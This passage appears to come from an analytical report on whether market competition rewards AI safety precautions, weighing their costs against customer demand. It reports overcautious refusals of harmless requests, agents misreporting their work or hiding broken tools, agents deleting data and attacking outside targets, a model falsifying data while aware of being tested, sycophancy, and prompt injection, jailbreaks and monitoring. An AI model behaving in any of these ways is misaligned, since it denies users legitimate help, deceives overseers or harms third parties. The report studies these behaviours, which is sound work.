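The cross-term x links the two. If x is positive, work on one makes the other more expensive. If x is negative, doing both together is cheaper. Adding 1 of each costs 2 when x = 0, 3 when x = 0.5 and only 1 when x = −0.5. (The cross-term cannot go below −1, or some combinations would have a negative cost. Laufer and colleagues print this limit without the minus sign, which would rule out their own basic example.)

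With an equal split and no regulation, the developer would add 0.25 of both performance and safety at x = 0, 0.5 of each at x = −0.5, and only about 0.17 of each at x = 0.5. Customers pay the same for safety in all three cases, so how much safety the developer adds depends heavily on whether the work also helps or hinders performance.

The cross-term also affects how the companies respond to regulation. When it is negative, a developer subject to a safety standard goes beyond the minimum and improves performance as well. When it is strongly positive, the developer and the specialist divide the work. If the standard applies to only one of them, that company handles safety and the other handles performance.

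A rule that applies only to specialists could therefore encourage developers to concentrate on capability and leave safety to their customers. That would work poorly for dangers that customers cannot fix.

### Why Tsoy finds no such effect

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard on the firms' products never reduces safety, whereas in Laufer and colleagues' model it can. Tsoy says the results differ because Laufer and colleagues assume quadratic costs and don't model competition and bargaining directly. Judging from the formulas, the shape of the costs and the timing of the bargaining seem to matter more than competition.

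In Laufer and colleagues' model, each further step costs the specialist more than the last. Without a standard, the specialist adds the same 0.25 regardless of what the developer does, so any cut by the developer makes the final product less safe. A weak standard protects the developer from that consequence. In Tsoy's model, firms pay the same price for every example and always bring the total up to k. If the provider cuts its contribution, the firms replace it in full even without a standard, so a standard below k gives the provider no new opportunity to leave the work to them.

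A standard above k makes the firms buy more data than they want. The provider's cheaper examples then save the firms more money, so the provider has a reason to do at least as much as before.

The models also differ in when the companies bargain. In Tsoy's model, the provider negotiates its fee after doing its safety work, so firms with more left to do pay less. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree on the split beforehand, and the developer keeps its percentage however little it contributes.

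Whether weak rules backfire in practice therefore depends on how easily the downstream firm can replace the missing work and whether the price accounts for its absence. A long, fixed-price contract for a model that is hard to retrain would be closer to Laufer and colleagues' case.

Even in Tsoy's model, a very strict standard lowers profits and may lead firms to stop using AI or the provider to leave the market. Fines paid by the companies can also raise k by increasing the avoidable cost of accidents, and government subsidies can raise it by lowering the price of safety data. With β = 1, either doubling that cost or halving that price would raise k by about 41%, as long as the firms are still adding data of their own.

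### Which precautions the result covers

Tsoy assumes that additional safety training never makes the AI less useful, so the result does not show that competition already gives AI companies enough reason to be safe. Tsoy does not deny that safety can reduce performance. In the model, each firm has already chosen the most profitable balance between safety and usefulness, and more data helps it reach that balance with fewer errors.

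On this assumption, a firm never considers a precaution if the loss of usefulness would outweigh the benefit of fewer accidents. The over-investment result therefore applies to precautions that raise quality. It does not show that competing firms would delay a release or restrict a model that customers wanted unrestricted.

Tsoy suggests that firms could use technical methods to keep the performance cost down, and cites one by Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. Their method estimates which changes to a model would damage its general abilities and removes those changes from each step of safety training. They tested it on two small open models, scoring how well each followed instructions:

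| Model | Before safety training | After ordinary safety training | After training with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |

The method recovered nearly all of the loss in the second model but only about 60% in the first. It also increased training time, in one comparison from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes.

Safety training can also make a model refuse more harmless requests without making it much less capable. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason about whether a request was harmful before answering. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 64.8 on tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, down from 65.5 before the training. But on harmless requests, many of which resemble harmful ones, its false refusals rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. Extra training on harmless requests reduced the rate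 to 22.3%, still almost five times the original.

Ordinary customers would make fewer of these borderline requests, so the figures overstate how often the model would annoy them. The figures still show that a developer can preserve a model's test scores and give customers a reason to leave. The review *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety, usefulness and users' preferences together instead of assuming that safety must reduce usefulness, though the same evidence gives no reason to assume that it never does.

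Tsoy also assumes that no firm gains enough of an advantage from AI to drive its rivals out of the market. This assumption fits travel agencies with similar chatbots better than developers racing for a single prize. If a firm could eliminate its competitors by crossing some threshold, its incentives would change abruptly at that point, and the formula for k might no longer apply.

Finally, Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The accidents in the model are fairly small, happen more often as people use the product more, and cost the firm money each time. A firm can learn from them and compare the cost of prevention with the cost of the next accident. A catastrophe might happen only once, and most of its victims might have no connection with the firm.

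In an extension of the model, firms can train separately against several types of accident, and the formula for k applies to each type using only the losses that the firm itself would bear. With β = 1, a firm that would bear 1% of the damage from a type of accident does a tenth as much work to prevent it as it would if it bore all of the damage. If it would bear none, it does no work on that type, however strong the competition for its other customers.

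## Which precautions at AI developers improve the product, and which cost capability?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams lose a unit of score for every unit of safety, while the travel agencies in Tsoy's model lose nothing by being safer. Real precautions vary too much for either assumption to fit them all. Researchers have measured how some precautions affect test scores, refusals and computing costs, but they have much less data on how much delays and interruptions harm customers.

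Many of the latest figures come from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. These reports usually compare a new model with the previous one. The new model is also more capable, so nobody can credit the whole difference to one precaution. Academic researchers often train the same model with and without a precaution, which is a better test, but they mostly use small open models.

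### Training on human preferences

In training on human preferences, people compare a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. With InstructGPT in 2022, the gain in helpfulness outweighed some loss of skill at translation and question answering. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such training can also reduce reading comprehension. The technique is now so common that it gives no developer much of an advantage, but a chatbot without it would presumably struggle to find buyers.

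Training a model to refuse harmful requests can reduce capability much more, especially in reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one such model on 1,000 harmful questions with suitable replies. One version of the training data gave a short fixed thought and a flat refusal for each question, while the other gave long reasoning before the reply. They then tested the model's mathematics and science, and counted how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

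| Stage of training | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After it learned to reason | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After safety training with long reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at these tests than before it had learned to reason. The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so its drawback was almost entirely the lost capability.

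A model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lost only one percentage point on the science test after training on the long examples, which another DeepSeek model had written. Huang and colleagues guessed that examples do less damage when they resemble a model's own writing. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a smaller model rewrite its safety examples in its own words before training on them. The model's reasoning accuracy was 57.8% before any safety training. It fell to 18.5% after training on the original short refusals and to 48.7% after training on the rewritten ones. Rewriting removed about three quarters of the loss, while the safety score fell from 99.5% to 96.3%. With another set of examples, rewriting recovered only 3.4 of the 17 points lost.

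Mixing other tasks into safety training can also help limit the loss of accuracy. In *SAVeR²*, Sun and colleagues included mathematics and coding problems, and limited any change that would have harmed reasoning. Their 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 73.4 to 73.8 on general tests and from 66 to 94 on safety. Their largest model, with 671 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points on a broad test of knowledge. So the loss of accuracy can be close to zero, at least on these tests.

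### Refusals of harmless requests

Sun and colleagues' method preserved test scores but increased refusals of harmless requests. The other methods they compared it with ranged from almost no wrongful refusals to nearly two thirds:

| Safety training | Harmless requests refused | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3 |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7% | 97.1 |
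| SAVeR² | 22.3% | 96.1 |

Safer models generally refuse more, but how much more depends heavily on the method. SAVeR² is about as safe as RealSafe-R1 and makes roughly a third as many false refusals. A developer that switched from RealSafe-R1 to SAVeR² would improve its product with almost no loss of safety.

Commercial developers report similar improvements. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones. OpenAI also trained Astra to be stricter with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Anthropic uses signals of an account's trustworthiness to block fewer legitimate requests on its Opus 5 and 5.5 models. Knowing more about users lets a developer restrict dangerous help without restricting everyone, although new customers have had less chance to earn trust.

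### Fewer invented facts and false reports

Reducing invented facts is the most obvious candidate for a precaution that improves the product. OpenAI tests this on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models reported factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors on these conversations than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and improved most at the fastest settings, where it reasons little. The Next Web (2026) reports that the rate of invented or false statements (hallucinations) fell from 12.2% to 4.2%.

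Agents can also invent facts about their own work, for example by reporting tests they never ran. On coding tasks that OpenAI chose to elicit this behavior, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't working, Sol failed to report the problem ten times as often as Astra.

An agent that admits it couldn't search still hasn't done the job, but the customer can fix the tool and try again instead of discovering later that the report was worthless. Astra did not become less useful either. Its score on a test of clinical work rose from 60.5 to 64.7, with slightly shorter answers. But Astra is a stronger model in general, so the honesty work could still have reduced its capability.

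### Resistance to malicious instructions

An agent that reads email or web pages may encounter instructions planted by an attacker, such as hidden text with a command to forward the user's files. This is called prompt injection. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker that keeps generating new injections, while also training them to keep completing legitimate tasks.

In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol. The difference adds up because an agent may meet many attacks. If each attack had the same chance of success as in the tests, independent of the others, an agent that met 20 of them would fall for at least one 54% of the time with Sol and 4% of the time with Astra.

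In a harder, outside test, the security company Gray Swan gave attackers up to 15 attempts at each of a set of tasks. At least one attempt succeeded in 27.0% of cases with Sol and 8.5% with Astra.

These attacks usually harm the customer, so even a developer that doesn't care about outsiders has reason to stop them. Customers may also refuse to give an agent access to their email or bank account unless they trust it to ignore attackers' instructions. Resistance to attack can therefore open up uses that greater capability alone would not.

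### Filters on dangerous requests

The filters that check requests and answers are separate AI systems called classifiers. They mainly guard against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. Anthropic's first filters of this kind cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to the company's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

However, the filters were expensive to run. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they needed 23.7% more computing power. For every 100 chips used to answer customers, the developer needed about 24 more for the filters, so it had to pass on the cost, accept a lower profit or serve fewer people. The filters also led to refusals in an extra 0.38% of a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19.

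*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the compute its classifiers need. A simple detector, called a probe, uses numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer, so it needs almost no extra compute. A larger classifier checks the conversation only when the probe finds something suspicious, which happens in about 5.5% of traffic.

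| Version of the filter | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attack attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Reads question and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final version uses about 1% more computing power and is the hardest to break. Anthropic says that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. In the table, which compares the versions more directly, they fell by only about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The saving in computing power is much better established than the drop in refusals.

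This saving from research can turn a precaution that slows capability into one that improves the product. Suppose the original filters lowered a developer's score by 2%, through higher prices and slower answers, while schools and banks that liked the protection raised it by 0.5%, for a net effect of −1.5%. If the loss fell in proportion to the computing cost, it would drop to about 0.1%. The same filters would then raise the score by 0.4%, even though customers valued them exactly as much as before.

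Few buyers are likely to choose a chatbot because it refuses to help with nerve gas, so the true gain may be close to zero. Even then, a competitor that did without the improved filters would save only about 1% of its computing power.

### Claude Fable 5

The same type of filter can reduce capability far more if it covers many topics. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing system. If a filter detected such a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice.

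Anthropic deliberately made these filters too broad. In biology they initially blocked almost everything, and *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) lists laboratory methods and molecular mechanisms among the blocked subjects. Biologists who paid for the new model often got responses from the older, weaker one, though this fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions overall.

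The filters clearly reduced capability for these customers, but the realistic alternative was a later release. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

Anthropic announced narrower biology filters on 7 August, 59 days after the release. For a rough comparison, suppose Fable 5 improved every session by the same amount over Opus 4.8. Customers would have lost 59 days of that improvement if Anthropic had waited for the new filters. Because it released with the broad filters instead, they lost at most 5% of it, or about three days' worth.

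The comparison somewhat understates the loss from the broad filters. Biologists who gave up on Fable 5 would have started fewer sessions, which would have lowered the measured share of blocked sessions. Their sessions may also be worth more than average. But even if the true loss were five times as large, it would be only about 15 days.

Fable 5 also remained a strong product with its restrictions in place. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 led Artificial Analysis's index of AI models by four points with the fallback switched on. Opus 4.8, which ranked second, answered the requests that triggered the filter.

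Anthropic has since reduced the cost to customers:

- In its tests, the August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Everyday health questions and much clinical work now reach Fable 5, but virology, toxicology and the design of molecules do not.
- By August, blocked biology requests went to the newer Opus 5, so customers lost less when a filter was wrong.
- With Fable 5.1 in September, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

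Some of Fable 5's safeguards were at first invisible to users, but Anthropic apologised and made them visible after complaints. In a statement in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company said that people can work around visible safeguards more easily, so it would have to block more harmless requests for a while.

Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse, which could put off companies that want their data deleted at once. Axios reports that Anthropic later introduced a system for businesses that it considers equivalent to keeping no data. Evidence on buyers is needed to determine how many customers these restrictions drove away.

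### Monitoring agents and limiting what they do

Filters screen for dangerous requests, but an agent can also cause harm while doing an ordinary task. Whenever Astra uses tools, inside OpenAI or for customers, OpenAI has another AI system monitor its actions and written reasoning. OpenAI calls the computing power this takes "significant", which is too vague to compare with the 1% for Anthropic's filters.

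The benefit of monitoring depends on how much a customer uses agents. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra, and the monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking. That is about one task in 1,600. A person who gives an agent ten tasks a week might see one case in three years, while a company that runs 100,000 tasks a month could expect about 63 each month. That company has a good commercial reason to want monitoring, if somebody can stop the agent in time.

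A developer can also make an agent ask permission before it buys something or sends certain messages. OpenAI tested this rule in simulated workplaces with deliberately confusing instructions:

| | Sol, no rule | Sol, with rule | Astra, no rule | Astra, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unwanted outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

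Each request for permission takes up the customer's time. With Sol, the rule requiring these requests prevented about 11 unwanted outcomes per 100 tests, which could easily justify the interruptions. With Astra, it prevented 0.4 per 100, because the model already behaved much better without the rule. A customer might still want the rule for purchases but find it tiresome for everything else. Better training can therefore make some restrictions unnecessary, and cheaper filters can make others affordable.

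The Next Web reports that companies cannot use Astra until an administrator switches it on, and that it refuses one whole kind of work, writing programs that demonstrate how to exploit a security flaw. Security researchers often need such programs to convince others that a flaw is real. OpenAI planned to give approved security teams a version that refuses fewer of their requests, so for them the limit would mostly mean waiting for approval.

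### Security of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without paying to develop it, and can remove its safeguards. OpenAI encrypts saved copies of Astra, restricts access to them, and isolates the systems where it trains and tests the model. OpenAI also paused internal work that did not meet its new rules until staff had fixed it.

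Customers hardly notice security against model theft. Its commercial value comes mainly from keeping a rival's score down. Suppose two firms have scores of 60 and 40 and split the market in proportion to them. If the weaker firm stole the leader's model and its score rose to 55, the leader's share would fall from 60% to about 52%. Preventing a theft with a 5% chance of happening would therefore be worth about 0.4 percentage points of market share. The leader would lose the same amount if the security rules slowed its own research enough to lower its score by about 1.6%.

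Whether securing model weights benefits a developer commercially depends on the chance of theft and the time researchers lose to security measures, neither of which outsiders can observe well. Anthropic's filter against copying has a similar commercial value, though Anthropic justifies it by the risk that competitors would release the copied abilities without safeguards.

### Dangerous-capability tests before release

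Developers test whether a model could help with weapons or hacking, and may also hire outsiders to look for signs of deception. Anthropic's programme paying outsiders to find jailbreaks in Fable 5 involved over 1,000 hours of testing. Twenty-five people working full-time could do that in about a week, so such testing need not cause a long delay.

Outside testers may get very little time with a model. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had three days with OpenAI's Astra, a small demand on the company's time. Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol, but it often mentioned that it might be being tested. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's behaviour, so OpenAI learned little from the test.

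Some tests don't have to delay a release. Anthropic tested its improved filters on a month of real traffic to a model already on sale, without letting them block any answers. A developer can't test a model's most dangerous abilities this way, because the public would already have access to them.

Tests can also improve the product. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions explicitly ruled out the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. A company that uses agents for security work could apply that finding immediately by stating in its instructions what is off limits.

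OpenAI also requires Astra models to pass an alignment evaluation before its staff can use them. This could slow a capability race even if the public release date stayed the same, because the company's own researchers have to wait for a better coding assistant. Developers' past conduct is better evidence than their test results of how they respond when tests call for a longer delay.

### Would safety laws add only 1–2%?

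If most precautions are this cheap, laws that require them should be cheap too. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog essay, estimates that the safety laws under discussion would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model. It mainly considers California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both now law, which require large developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic risks and report what they find.

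The estimate starts from the budgets of two organisations that already do such tests, roughly $5 million a year for METR and $15 million for Apollo. The essay assumes that a large developer would spend $25 million on the same work and that training OpenAI's next major model would cost $25–75 billion. Testing would then add at most 0.1% to the cost of training. People at AI companies told the blogger that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1% in total. The essay adds perhaps another 1% for future laws on independent audits and tracking the location of chips.

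The result depends heavily on the price of the training run. The 1% allowance comes to $250 million on a $25 billion run. If the same obligations also cost $250 million on a $2.5 billion run, they would add 10% to its price. According to the essay, its figure could be wrong by a factor of ten.

More importantly, the estimate covers the cost of looking for danger but mostly leaves out the cost of responding to it. If a required test shows that a model can help make a weapon, a responsible developer may need filters, monitoring or a delay. Filters and monitoring add to the cost of serving customers, which is separate from the cost of training. The first version of Anthropic's filters added 23.7% to the computing cost of serving customers, though the current version adds only about 1%.

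The essay's 1% estimate includes some delay, but a long delay would exceed it. Suppose a model cost $50 billion to train and would bring in an extra $20 billion of profit a year. If a one-month hold cost the developer a month of that profit, the loss would be about $1.7 billion, or 3.3% of the training cost, even if no customer left permanently. The estimate also leaves out sales lost to wrongful refusals and to restrictions on what agents may do.

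The 1–2% figure is a plausible estimate of what the two laws directly require of the largest developers, but it doesn't include the cost of making a dangerous model safe to sell. The essay also points out that better security makes it harder for foreign competitors to steal American models, a benefit the percentage leaves out.

A rough figure is enough for the essay's comparison of the United States and China, since a tenfold American advantage in computing power would shrink only to about 9.8 times. The percentage matters even less between two American companies, because the laws apply to both.

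### The precautions compared

The signs below are judgements about a typical paying customer. A biologist or security researcher would judge several of them differently.

| Precaution | Likely gain | Likely loss | Likely effect on the score | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | More helpful answers | Some skill at translation, reading and question answering | Raises it | Strong, but from older models |
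| Refusal training for reasoning models | Fewer harmful answers; little direct gain for most buyers | From almost no accuracy to more than half of it; wrongful refusals | Lowers it, unless the method is careful | Strong for open models, weak for commercial ones |
| Work against invented facts | Fewer errors and false reports | None measured | Raises it | Moderate; compares different models |
| Resistance to malicious instructions | Safer use of email, files and payments | Extra training | Raises it | Moderate; mostly the developer's own tests |
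| Narrow filters on weapons requests | Little for most buyers | Once 23.7% more computing power, now about 1%; a few refusals | Close to zero since the improvement | Strong on computing power, moderate on refusals |
| Broad filters, as on Fable 5 | Earlier release of a better model | Weaker answers in biology and cybersecurity | Raises it compared with waiting; lowers it compared with no filter | Moderate; the value of lost work is unknown |
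| Monitoring of agents | A chance to stop rare but serious damage | "Significant" computing cost | Unclear; best for heavy users | Weak |
| Security of model weights | Rivals cannot steal the lead | Slower internal research | Unclear | Weak |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Faults found before customers meet them | Days of testing, or months if a test leads to a delay | Lowers it if the release has to wait | Weak on the cost of delay |
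| Limits on autonomy | Fewer unwanted purchases and messages | Interruptions and blocked tasks | Raises it for error-prone agents, less so for reliable ones | Moderate on the gain, weak on the loss |

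## Do customers give more business to safer AI?

The signs in the comparison above can be partly checked against surveys, spending records and app data. Businesses and individuals need to be considered separately, because a company pays for its AI's mistakes in refunds and repairs, while someone chatting at home may never notice a mistake.

### What business buyers say they want

In a 2024 survey by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic, organisations cited security and safety more often than any other reason for moving to a new language model. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2024), 46% mentioned security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% expanded capabilities.

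The gaps are small, and the top answer, "security and safety", covers different concerns. A bank that fears leaks of its documents and a school that fears harmful answers would both choose it, though neither is asking a developer to hold back a dangerous model.

Performance mattered more in Menlo's next survey. Between 30 June and 10 July 2025, Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at companies building AI applications and concluded that performance drives their choice of model. Only 11% had changed supplier in the past year. Another 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23% had not switched at all.

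Such loyalty implies a low decisiveness r, at least in the short run. If few customers leave their supplier in a year, a more reliable rival wins business slowly, and a supplier loses little from a two-month hold. But customers want their own supplier's newest model. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users had adopted Claude 4 Sonnet.

The venture capital firm a16z, an investor in OpenAI, used an outside company to survey executives at 100 large corporations. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) report in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* that over a third preferred closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Their reasons included data security, the speed of improvement and a shortage of in-house AI staff. When an established supplier offered a suitable product, 65% preferred it, partly out of trust.

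These buyers may treat security as an entry requirement. A bank won't buy from a supplier that fails its security review, but it may buy no more from one that passes easily than from one that barely passes. The gain in perceived quality, q, would then be large up to the bank's standard and close to zero beyond it.

### What businesses buy

Anthropic presents itself as a safety-focused developer, so its sales seem to offer a test of whether customers give more business to safer AI. The expense-management company Ramp counts how many of its business customers pay each AI developer. According to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026), Anthropic passed OpenAI on this measure for the first time in April 2026. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's economist Kharazian (2026), gives the figures for October.

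| Source and date | Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Who produced the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, July 2025 | Share of AI workloads | 32% | 25% | An investor in Anthropic |
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | Large companies using the developer's models in production | 44% | 78% | An investor in OpenAI |
| Axios, April 2026 | Ramp customers paying the developer | 34.4% | 32.3% | Ramp |
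| Kharazian, October 2026 | Ramp customers paying the developer | 44.8% | 40.6% | Ramp |

Each investor's survey found the company it had invested in ahead, but differences between the samples could explain this without bias. Menlo included startups and weighted answers by the scale of each company's use. Wang and colleagues surveyed only large companies and left out coding startups, a group likely to favour Claude.

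Many businesses also buy from both developers. In October, 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid for some AI. Since 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, at least 28.6% must have paid both, which is about half of those paying for any AI. These businesses can give more work to the developer they find more reliable without dropping the other.

Anthropic's market share doesn't show that customers reward safety, mainly because its models are also among the most capable. Menlo dates the company's rise to the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and attributes it primarily to coding, where Claude had 42% of the market and OpenAI had 21%. In the a16z survey, 75% of Anthropic's customers were using one of its two most advanced models, and executives cited rapid gains in capability.

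Consumers' use of Claude also suggests that they choose it for its capability. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Claude was the main assistant for only 7% of them, but it had a 33% share of coding tasks. A reputation for safety should help most with private matters, yet Claude's share was significantly lower for companionship than for coding. Still, a coding model that reports its failures is both more useful and safer, so part of Claude's appeal to programmers may come from safety precautions that improve the product.

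The share of Ramp's customers paying SpaceXAI, a less cautious developer that makes the chatbot Grok, rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October, the fastest growth of any developer. Grok's makers introduced it in 2023 as a chatbot that would answer questions most others reject. But Kharazian credits SpaceXAI's growth to a good coding product and a popular agent, so it is no better evidence that customers prefer permissive AI than Anthropic's growth is that they prefer safer AI.

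### Claude Fable 5 and its cheaper successor

Sales of Claude Fable 5, which has broad filters and 30-day data retention, may show how much business a developer loses by restricting a model. A month after its release, the model accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI and 23% of their spending on its models.

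Ramp attributes Fable 5's weak uptake to its price, which was about twice Sol's per token. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Ramp's economist also linked the weak uptake to the data-retention rules. The filters interrupted few sessions, so they probably mattered less than price to most buyers. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* gives further evidence that price matters in this market, describing businesses that have set cheaper models as the default for all their staff.

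Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in late July. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that Opus 5 soon passed Fable 5 in business spending. According to WVU (2026), a West Virginia University newsletter, Opus 5 also cost half as much as Fable 5, had no mandatory data retention, had about 85% fewer interventions by safety filters, and scored better on two benchmarks. Any of these differences could have attracted customers, so the shift in spending does not show how much they disliked Fable 5's filters.

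### What individuals would pay for

Zou's survey included a choice experiment, which can separate the effects of features that real products combine. Each participant made six choices between two imaginary AI plans and could also choose neither. Zou randomly varied each plan's monthly price, whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the company trained models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou estimated how strongly each feature affected people's choices and divided that by the effect of a one-dollar change in price.

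| Feature to avoid | Value per month |
|---|---|
| Human review of conversations | $11.20 |
| Sponsored answers | $6.46 |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 |

The value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks. Overall, a guarantee against human review made people 11.6 percentage points more likely to choose a plan. If two otherwise equal plans split the market 50/50, adding the guarantee to one would shift the split to about 62/38. Under the contest rule with r = 1, a plan would need a score about 60% higher than its rival's to get the same split.

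Real customers would probably respond much less. The experiment showed participants the guarantee as they were choosing, but about 60% of them did not know whether their own assistant trained on their conversations. Over 80% said they were concerned about how companies used their data, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. The dollar values come from hypothetical purchases. Zou works for the company Profound.

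The experiment also measured privacy, which can conflict with other kinds of safety. A developer may need staff to read suspicious conversations to find out whether someone is planning an attack. Participants would have paid the most to avoid having staff read their conversations, so such monitoring could lower q even though it protects the public.

Zou also found that 59% of people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT trusted Claude more. Yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of all participants, about eight times Claude's share. Among Claude's users, 76% put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who had only heard of it. Zou cannot tell whether using Claude creates trust or whether people who already trust it are more likely to use it.

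### After the Pentagon dispute

A public dispute in early 2026 made a difference between AI developers unusually visible to consumers. Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, and lost its Pentagon contract on 27 February. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later, and Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States the next day.

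Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives estimates from the app-data company Sensor Tower. Claude's American downloads rose 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, roughly doubling in two days. Its app subscription revenue rose 28% and then 25%. Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on the Saturday as on the Friday.

The effect on ChatGPT's use was much smaller. Its daily American users fell by 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday, but were then only 2% below the previous week's level. ChatGPT's worldwide mobile audience was about 60 times Claude's, so gaining even 2% of it would have more than doubled Claude's audience.

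*Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), from the app-data company Apptopia, shows that by June Claude had twelve times as many daily American app users as at the start of the year, while ChatGPT had lost 12% of its daily users. But Apptopia concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile users. From January to May, the share of Claude's users who also used ChatGPT rose from 58.3% to 65.8%. Many people seem to have added Claude without giving up ChatGPT.

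Claude also gained paying customers. Their number rose by about 75% between January and June, according to card data from 28 million American consumers cited in The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). However, EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* places the steepest rise from late January through February, which means that rise began weeks before Anthropic lost the contract. New products and a popular marketing campaign came at about the same time.

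The dispute is therefore reasonable evidence that a principled refusal can attract consumers, but weak evidence about how many stay because of it. It also provides little evidence about demand for a safer product, since Claude worked the same way for consumers before and after the dispute. Digiday observed that the public was responding to a visible fight rather than the detailed terms, and Axios reported that OpenAI's deal contained similar limits.

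### Do users prefer flattery?

Customers may also reward a model for behaviour that makes it less safe, such as *sycophancy*, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too much. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read a reply to an imaginary personal conflict. In the other, participants discussed their own real conflicts with a chatbot for eight rounds.

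Participants rated flattering replies about 9% higher in quality in both experiments. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. But the flattering replies left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. A developer that reduced flattery would therefore help its users' friends and relatives but would risk losing users.

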